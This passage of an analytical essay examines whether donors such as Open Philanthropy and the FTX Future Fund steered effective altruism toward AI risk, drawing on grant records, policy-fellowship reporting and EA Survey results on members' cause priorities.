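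### What donations do to research

David Thorstad, the philosopher who doubts published estimates of existential risk, described three ways EA's money could distort research. It can buy prestige, because an institute at Oxford or a sponsored symposium makes a subject look more serious. It can change what people study, because well-funded research posts attract scholars who would rather work on something else. And it can change which opinions get published, because scholars try to please funders or funders reward work that appeals to them. One of his examples was $1.5 million in prizes for short arguments about the risks of AI.

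Funding steers scholars when they switch topics for a job or soften an opinion for a grant. Funders can also select scholars by rewarding agreement. Buying prestige may involve neither, because it can change how outsiders see a field without changing anyone's work. Thorstad called these accounts sketches and didn't estimate how many scholars had switched topics or softened their opinions.

He also thinks effective altruists defer too much to a few celebrated figures, including Yudkowsky, whose record of predictions he considers poor. Such deference means that if a few of these figures changed their minds, whether honestly or for money, they could move a large community, though it doesn't explain where they got their views. Karnofsky's change of mind, for example, affected hundreds of millions of dollars.

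In a later post, Thorstad compared EA's donors with wealthy donors in Rome as it became Christian and in Gilded Age America. He argued that philanthropists find it hard to criticise the system that made them rich, and that they apply methods from their own industries in fields where those methods may not work. He suggested that effective altruists' own social and financial position might help explain why they were unsympathetic to critics who wanted institutional change.

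Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher who defends EA, replied in the comments that this was psychologising. He said that effective altruists might have principled reasons for rejecting anti-capitalist politics, and that a critic should argue that they are wrong before explaining why they are biased. A commenter called Jason answered that the better concept was conflict of interest, because critics are normally expected only to point out a serious conflict, not to prove that it biased a decision. Chappell objected that anyone could be accused of a conflict. Thorstad, for example, is a humanities professor, and his colleagues might think less of him if he praised billionaires.

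Jason then argued that outsiders have more reason to ask about someone's motives when they can't check the decision themselves. He placed billionaire philanthropy between a chess game, where everyone can see the moves, and a politician's vote based on classified information, because donors often have good reasons to keep information private and outsiders can't fully check their decisions. He wasn't persuaded that Moskovitz and Tuna had a significant conflict of interest over anti-capitalist projects, but he thought the argument was stronger for billionaires as a class. He also thought it obvious that people's beliefs about what funders will pay for affect what they propose.

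Chappell is right that a donor's motives don't settle whether AI risk deserves the money. His argument is weaker if the question is why the movement changed, because asking about people's motives then addresses the question rather than avoiding it. Jason's point matters most for individual grants, where the funder's full reasoning is often private.

Another commenter on Thorstad's post noted that Open Philanthropy also funded work on reducing mass incarceration and on macroeconomic policy when the movement had little interest in either. Neither became one of EA's top-rated causes. This is evidence against simple versions of donor steering, since funding from EA's largest donor was not enough to turn the movement toward these causes, although more money over more years might have been.

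### The paper some colleagues wanted to stop

Individual cases can show that pressure or fear existed, but not how much of the turn it explains, because nobody knows how many people felt it or what they would have done without it.

The best-known case is that of Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, and Luke Kemp. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argued that existing ways of studying existential risk were not yet fit for purpose and might even increase the danger. They criticised what they called the techno-utopian approach, which they considered by far the most influential in the field, and called for more democracy and a wider range of views.

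In a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, Cremer described how colleagues had received the paper. More than 20 people reviewed it, about half of them chosen because they were likely to be sceptical, and the published version was the 28th. Many reviewers who were effective altruists argued with it carefully and improved it. Others tried to stop its publication, largely for fear of offending important funders. Some of them, often senior scholars, said privately that criticising central figures in EA could cost people funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer added: "We don't know if these concerns are warranted."

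MacAskill replied by offering to find money for detailed criticism of EA and longtermism. A grantmaker called Nick wrote that he would not hold such a paper against its authors or their institutions when making grants. Another commenter said that whoever had warned Cremer and Kemp did not speak for Open Philanthropy. A former CEA employee who was about to join Open Philanthropy pointed out that it had regularly funded Cremer's institute, and that Kemp's centre at Cambridge didn't appear in its grants database and so had no grants to lose.

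Cremer largely agreed. She had asked the senior scholars for evidence of the threat and found their arguments unconvincing, and her own experience of people at Open Philanthropy suggested the opposite. She was worried because scholars with influence over junior researchers' jobs and funding had believed the threat and acted on it. Even a tolerant funder can have this effect if it pays for so much of a field that people start guessing what it wants.

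Cremer protected the scholars' privacy, so outsiders can't check what they said or how hard they pushed. Some readers who supported the paper's publication thought it was poorly argued, which could account for part of its reception. But fear of this kind leaves few traces, since it mainly stops people from writing things. If it was common, researchers on existential risk agreed less than they appeared to. Even then, people would have been keeping quiet about their doubts five years after Open Philanthropy had made AI a priority, which is not evidence that anyone took up AI for money.

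### Bankman-Fried's money

Bankman-Fried affected EA more suddenly than any other donor. In February 2022 the FTX Future Fund (2022), which he financed with smaller contributions from three colleagues, announced that it would give away at least $100 million that year and could give up to $1 billion. Nick Beckstead was its chief executive, and MacAskill was on the team. *FTX Future Fund and Longtermism* (2022) roughly estimated Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants at $100 million a year, about the same as the new fund's minimum.

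By the middle of June the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. It gave $34 million to effective altruism itself, $30 million to work on pandemics and recovery from catastrophes, and $20 million to AI. The AI share varied with who chose the grants:

| Who proposed the grants | Total | Share for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fund staff | $73 million | 7% |
| Applicants to an open call | $27 million | 19% |
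| Outside "regrantors" with their own budgets | $31 million | 35% |

The regrantors, more than 100 people whose names the fund kept private, were considerably keener on AI than the staff. One would expect the opposite if the donor's own team had been pushing a reluctant movement toward AI. However, the fund had picked the regrantors, which could explain their enthusiasm. In the comments on the launch, one reader worried that a small team judging many short proposals would favour established people at elite universities and known EA organisations.

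EA influenced Bankman-Fried before he funded it, and he did not bring longtermism to the movement. Crary recounts that MacAskill met him in 2012, when Bankman-Fried was an undergraduate, and advised him to earn money to give away. Bankman-Fried later funded organisations tied to people who had helped shape his plans. Fortune (2022) reported grants of $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which MacAskill had co-founded, and $15 million to Longview, a grantmaking organisation that listed both MacAskill and Beckstead as advisers. These are conflicts of interest in Jason's sense, whether or not the grants were good.

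FTX, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed that November. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote in *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned* that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had promised. A court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The collapse showed how dependent on one person EA had become in nine months.

In the comments on the resignation letter, Kerry Vaughan wrote that many staff had left Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research, early on because they worried about his risk-taking and his handling of money and ownership. Vaughan believed that this was widely known among EA leaders, though any fraud was not, and that they hadn't spoken up sooner because they feared making powerful enemies in the community. One former employee called the summary inaccurate and said there was no elaborate conspiracy, while another thought it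 was overstated in one respect but not fundamentally wrong. If Vaughan was right, people hesitated to criticise a major donor's conduct, which is a serious failing but not direct evidence about why they cared about AI.

### Fellows in Washington

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Brendan Bordelon, Politico, October 2023) describes Open Philanthropy's influence on American AI policy. It reports that the group was funding, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had effectively created the institute in 2022 and given it nearly $3 million for its first cohort. The three senators who led on AI legislation under Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

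Critics told Bordelon that the network diverted attention from harms AI was already causing, such as bias and misinformation. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared the network would lead to licensing rules that only the largest companies could satisfy. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that such rules would burden those companies and spare smaller ones. He said Open Philanthropy had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows, and that many of its grantees in AI policy didn't particularly share its concerns about catastrophe. Moskovitz, who had invested in Anthropic, promised to put any returns back into philanthropy.

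Both Horizon and Open Philanthropy said they did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk. But Bordelon found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. An organisation that advertises this way doesn't need to test applicants' beliefs, because the advertisement will attract people who already agree.

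The think tanks are an even clearer case of selection. Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to set up Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, whose founding director was Jason Matheny. In 2023 it gave the RAND Corporation $15.5 million for work on AI and biosecurity, to be spent at the discretion of its chief executive, who by then was Matheny. He had been arguing for work on existential risk since 2006. RAND answered that strict guidelines prevent funders from influencing its analysis, but a donor that selects an institution whose head it already agrees with has no need to influence it.

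In Fortune, Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings as covert influence. "Covert" is too strong for a programme that Open Philanthropy described on its own website, although a senator's constituents were unlikely to know who paid the fellow. Either way, the report is about what EA did with its money after its turn toward AI risk. It shows how a few donors brought a concern about AI into government years after Open Philanthropy had adopted it.

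In Techdirt's *2023: The Year of AI Panic*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies the culture of technology, tallied half a billion dollars in spending by EA organisations on AI existential risk since 2014, most of it from Open Philanthropy. By November 2025 her figure was more than $1 billion. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, quotes her conclusion that the movement is "top down" rather than "grassroots".

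The tally is good evidence that a few donors pay for most of the field. It doesn't establish the "top down" claim, because the totals don't show whether the groups' founders were worried about AI before the grants were available.

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, went much further, saying that "propaganda money" had turned Americans against AI. He cited polling in which 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in so many other ways that the gap is weak evidence of Open Philanthropy's influence. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers the billionaires talk about. Open Philanthropy answered that AI has enormous potential as well as unprecedented risks, and that leaders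 across the political spectrum share this view.

Sacks and Crary both attribute the prominence of AI risk to money, but they disagree about who benefits. Crary thinks longtermism protects AI companies, while Sacks, a venture capitalist who opposes regulating them, thinks donors are stirring up the public against them. A narrower version of the charge, in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), is that the donors are promoting regulation that would favour Anthropic, in which Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors. Coefficient Giving declined to comment. Moskovitz's investment is a conflict of interest over regulation today, but he made it in 2021, when Open Philanthropy had already been funding AI safety for six years.

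## What grant records and member surveys show

For its first decade, effective altruism gave most of its money to global health, even as members and critics argued about AI. Maule (2022), in *Historical EA funding data*, added up the public grant records of EA funders and found $2.6 billion in grants since 2012, about 63% of it for global health. Maule left out about a fifth of Open Philanthropy's grants, which went to areas such as criminal justice reform, and part of the 2022 total was a projection.

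Tallies like this depend on how someone sorts the grants. One reader of Maule's post found only $1.8 million in AI grants from Open Philanthropy for early 2022, less than a tenth of what the FTX Future Fund had given. Maule replied that Open Philanthropy's downloadable database kept only one label per grant. A single AI grant of more than $13 million therefore appeared there as "longtermism".

### Shares and amounts

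The claim that AI has taken money from global health could mean that global health gets a smaller share of EA funding or that it gets fewer dollars. Rubens (2025), an update also called *Historical EA funding data*, first concluded that EA funding had fallen steadily since 2022 and that AI was taking money from global health. Readers then pointed out that Open Philanthropy's database might lack as much as half of its 2025 spending on global catastrophic risks, that GiveWell expected to grant $350 million that year, and that Rubens had left out some growing funders. With better figures, Rubens withdrew the claim of an overall decline. GiveWell's funding had held steady while total EA funding grew, so global health's share had shrunk.

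A commenter calculated from Rubens's original figures that, between 2022 and 2024, grants for global health fell by 9% and grants for longtermist causes fell by 13%. Global health's share of the combined total therefore rose slightly.

The funders' own recent figures are more complete. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, reported in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the organization directed over $1 billion in 2025, more than 50% above its 2024 total. The AI and biosecurity figures below come from the organization's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, and the rest come from GiveWell.

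| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving: AI safety | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion (expected) |
| Coefficient Giving: biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million (by September) |
| GiveWell: grants from all its donors | $397 million | $418 million | about $1 billion (expected) |

AI safety's share of Coefficient Giving's funding rose from roughly a quarter in 2024 to roughly a third in 2025. Funding for everything else also grew, from about $500 million to about $650 million. Over $400 million of the 2025 money went to "global health and wellbeing", but that category covers much more than health in poor countries. Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) lists campaigns for chickens and for housing reform in California alongside tests for sickle cell disease.

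AI's share of effective altruist funding depends heavily on which funders are counted. AI got about 35% of Coefficient Giving's money in 2025. Adding the roughly $300 million a year that GiveWell raises from other donors lowers that share to about 27%. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn finances, allocated $34 million that year, about 86% of it to AI. Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that Coefficient Giving gave about a tenth as much as the Gates Foundation in 2025. The Gates Foundation pays for the same kinds of vaccines and bed nets as EA funders, and including it would cut AI's share to about 3%, though few people would call it an EA funder.

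### The billion for GiveWell

When Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) announced its previous commitment to GiveWell in 2023, GiveWell did not expect the support to continue past 2025. But in December 2025 the funder promised $175 million for 2026, a little over 10% of what it then planned to give that year. In July 2026 it added $825 million, bringing the 2026 total to $1 billion (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). Coefficient Giving called this a one-off surge, not a new steady state.

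Some of the money may well be paid out later. In *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), the charity evaluator GiveWell called the commitment "near-term" and expected its grants from all donors in 2026 to approach or exceed $1 billion. It had already granted over $400 million by July. Grantees can also take years to spend what they receive. In 2026 Coefficient Giving and GiveWell together gave the Against Malaria Foundation $276 million for some 90 million bed nets, to be distributed in the Democratic Republic of the Congo between 2027 and 2029.

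Coefficient Giving's 2026 commitments to GiveWell and to AI safety are therefore about equal. They are hard to reconcile with the $2 billion in expected giving that Smith reports for the year, because these two commitments alone would use all of it. Smith may have been counting payments rather than commitments.

Coefficient Giving has not turned back from AI despite the surge. It wants to spend faster because it expects much more money for global health in the coming years, depending on the value of "some extremely volatile assets". It did not name the assets, but Smith cites an estimate that the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion for philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's second reason was that advanced AI, if it goes well, could make the world so rich that poor people need less help later. Spending on bed nets now depends partly on forecasts about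 AI. In September, Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) acknowledged that the extra money it expects might be little or nothing.

### What the grants paid for

Individual grants are more useful than totals for telling whether donors selected people who already cared about AI risk or steered people towards it. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a summer programme that students ran as a side project to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. The programme became MATS, which now takes around 100 people at a time and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in the field. The students cared about AI risk before the grant, so the donor selected them. The engineers they trained are harder to classify, since some would presumably have done other work if nobody had paid for the programme.

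A 2026 grant looks more like steering, since Coefficient Giving openly says the grant is meant to change what people work on. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million to help Fields Medal winner Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. But the grant came more than ten years after the funder's first AI grants, so it can't help explain how the turn began.

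Berger's history slightly supports the view that people were persuaded by evidence. He worked mainly on global health and wellbeing for most of his time at the organisation, and writes in the letter that he was at first sceptical that work on AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. He says he changed his mind because for several years he expected AI progress to slow down and it didn't.

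### Who answers the EA Survey

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, conducts the EA Survey with help from the Centre for Effective Altruism. Participation is voluntary, and *Please Take the EA Survey 2024* (2024), the invitation to that year's round, offered one respondent $1,000 to donate to charity. There is no list of all effective altruists, so nobody can check how well the respondents represent them. Rethink Priorities suspects that less engaged people are less likely to answer. Less engaged people also tend to favour global health more, so the survey probably overstates the movement's support for work on AI risk.

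Survey respondents rate each cause on a five-point scale, from no resources to top priority, and can give several causes the top rating. In an early survey, MIRI already received the fourth-most donations from respondents, behind the three charities GiveWell had recommended in 2013. Global poverty was still rated far above AI risk in 2015, but AI risk has climbed steadily since then, and the two were level by 2024. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that about 1,850 people rated causes that year. Of these, 35% called AI risk a top priority and 30% called global health one.

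AI risk rose as a priority largely while most of the money was still going to global health. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, 41% of respondents chose the long-term future when they had to pick a single cause area. This counts against the simplest version of the funder explanation, in which members favor whichever cause gets the most money.

Money for building the movement may affect members' opinions more than money for malaria nets, because it pays for student groups, conferences and careers advice. In the comments on Elsey and Moss (2024), *EA Survey*, Devon Fritz cited an estimate that Open Philanthropy supplied 72% of this money and that most of it went to longtermist work. Fritz thought it remarkable that global health still ranked highest despite this. Moss agreed that global health would come out ahead on support per dollar of funding, but doubted that support rises in proportion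 to funding. He guessed that much of the influence on members came from the movement's leaders and was partly independent of funding.

### How many people changed their minds

In 2019, 42% of the 1,944 people who answered the question told Rethink Priorities that they had favoured a different cause when they joined. Of the 784 who wrote down their old cause, 57% (about 447 people) named global poverty. This suggests that about 23% of the 1,944 had moved away from global poverty, or about 24% if the switchers who didn't name their old cause were split the same way.

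A little over half of all switchers chose the long-term future when they had to pick one area. If that was also true of those who began with global poverty, about one respondent in eight had made the move toward AI that the critics describe.

Of the people who chose the long-term future, 55% had changed cause since joining, compared with 16% of those who chose global poverty. That is too many conversions for selection to be the whole explanation. However, the survey missed anyone who joined to fight poverty and left when the movement turned to AI. It also didn't ask why people changed cause, so we can't tell whether they were persuaded by an argument or switched for a job.

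How people were recruited also mattered. After controlling for other differences, Rethink Priorities found that members of LessWrong, the rationalists' forum, were about 20 percentage points more likely than others to choose the long-term future, while people who came to EA through Giving What We Can were 10 percentage points more likely to choose global poverty. In 2014 and 2015, only 3–5% of respondents had first heard of EA from 80,000 Hours, but by 2024 almost 16% had. As more recruits came from an organisation that ranked AI first, AI's rating could rise even if no existing member changed their mind.

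### Leaders and members

Leaders favour AI more than members do, at least among leaders invited to meetings. In 2024 Rethink Priorities surveyed 25 people at the Meta Coordination Forum, a gathering of decision-makers from EA's central organisations. On average they wanted 45% of EA's resources to go to longtermist causes and 23% to causes that help people in the near term. Members that year wanted about 35% and 37%, respectively. Both groups wanted about 24% to go to animal causes.

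When the leaders divided the resources among more specific causes, they gave AI 27% and global health 16%, though individual answers for global health ranged from about 5% to 40%. At the 2019 Leaders Forum, AI received a similar share and global health only 11%, so the leaders' answers shifted toward global health during years of rapid AI progress. They also agreed less in 2024 than in 2023 that the movement should promote AI safety more than its other ideas.

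Because there were only 25 respondents, inviting a few different people could produce changes like these. The organisers of the 2024 meeting chose guests particularly with branding and funding decisions in mind. Grayden, a commenter on Elsey and Moss, wrote that people who promote global health have historically not been invited to the Leaders Forum. If that is right, the leaders' preference for AI partly reflects who was invited.

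### After FTX's money disappeared

If funding drives members' priorities, the FTX Future Fund's closure should have lowered their ratings of the causes it supported, which included biosecurity and AI. Between the 2022 and 2024 surveys, biosecurity's rating fell as expected, but AI's rose. Agreement that the very long-term future is the most important consideration fell by about 0.1 on a five-point scale. Animal welfare also fits the funding explanation poorly, because its rating rose while grants for animals fell by 23%, by the commenter's reading of Rubens's figures.

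The collapse is a poor natural experiment. The 2022 survey ran in November and December, so it can't provide a clean "before" measurement. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that November, and two years of AI progress could easily have outweighed the effect of losing one donor. Biosecurity may have slipped because memories of the pandemic were fading.

AI safety also kept its main donor. Open Philanthropy gave it $168 million in 2024, more than eight times what the Future Fund had given the field in its few months of operation and more than five times what Open Philanthropy gave to biosecurity. Members moved toward AI and away from biosecurity, as they would have if they were following the remaining big funder.

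AI's average rating could also have risen without anyone changing their mind, if people who disliked the focus on AI and longtermism stopped answering the survey. The number of people rating causes fell from about 3,000 in 2022 to 1,850 in 2024. In December 2022, Rethink Priorities found that around half of respondents had concerns about EA's leaders and central organisations because of the FTX crisis. *Updates on Community Health Survey Results*, based on a survey a year later, reports that 39% of respondents said they had become less engaged over the past year and 29% more engaged, and that the focus on AI and longtermism was among the main reasons for dissatisfaction. Rethink Priorities can follow respondents who log in or give the same email address, but it could match only about a quarter of those from 2022 to an answer in 2024. The others may have left EA or just skipped the survey.

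The slight fall in support for longtermism would make sense if members had come to see AI as a danger within their own lifetimes. Members who rated AI highly in 2024 still wanted much more money for "longtermist" causes, but the survey's label for that category included global catastrophic risks, so someone worried only about people alive today could have chosen it.

### Why engaged members favour AI

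In 2024, highly engaged members gave 38.9% of resources to longtermist causes and 29.6% to causes that help people in the near term. Less engaged members gave 29.7% and 45.8%, respectively. Ballan reports that engagement predicted members' priorities far better than anything else Rethink Priorities tested.

In the 2019 survey, highly engaged members were more likely to have changed cause, perhaps because members learn the arguments for AI as they get more involved. But people who already find those arguments convincing may also be more likely to get involved and stay, which would produce the same gap.

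The increase in the share of highly engaged respondents, from 44% in 2019 to 55% in 2022, explains little of the rise in support for work on AI risk. Highly engaged respondents allocated about nine points more to longtermist causes than other respondents did, so the increase would raise the average allocation by only about one point. Elsey and Moss also found that support for work on AI risk rose in both groups.

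Employment is harder to rule out, because it is part of how the survey defines engagement. The description of the highest level mentions working at an EA-aligned organisation. In 2024, 42% of highly engaged members said their main way of doing good was full-time work on an important cause, compared with 12% of the others. Grayden objected that this definition classes people who work on global health outside EA as less engaged, even if they are just as committed. People whose salaries come from AI safety grants also have a financial reason to keep believing that AI safety matters.

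Moss replied that other measures of involvement show the same pattern. People who have taken the Giving What We Can pledge also lean toward longtermist causes. Some of them presumably work in AI safety, but the pledge is costly to keep and was originally about poverty. Highly engaged members also rate animal welfare higher than other members do. Maule expected animal charities to get only about 5% of EA's money in 2022, so anyone choosing a cause for its job prospects would have had better options.
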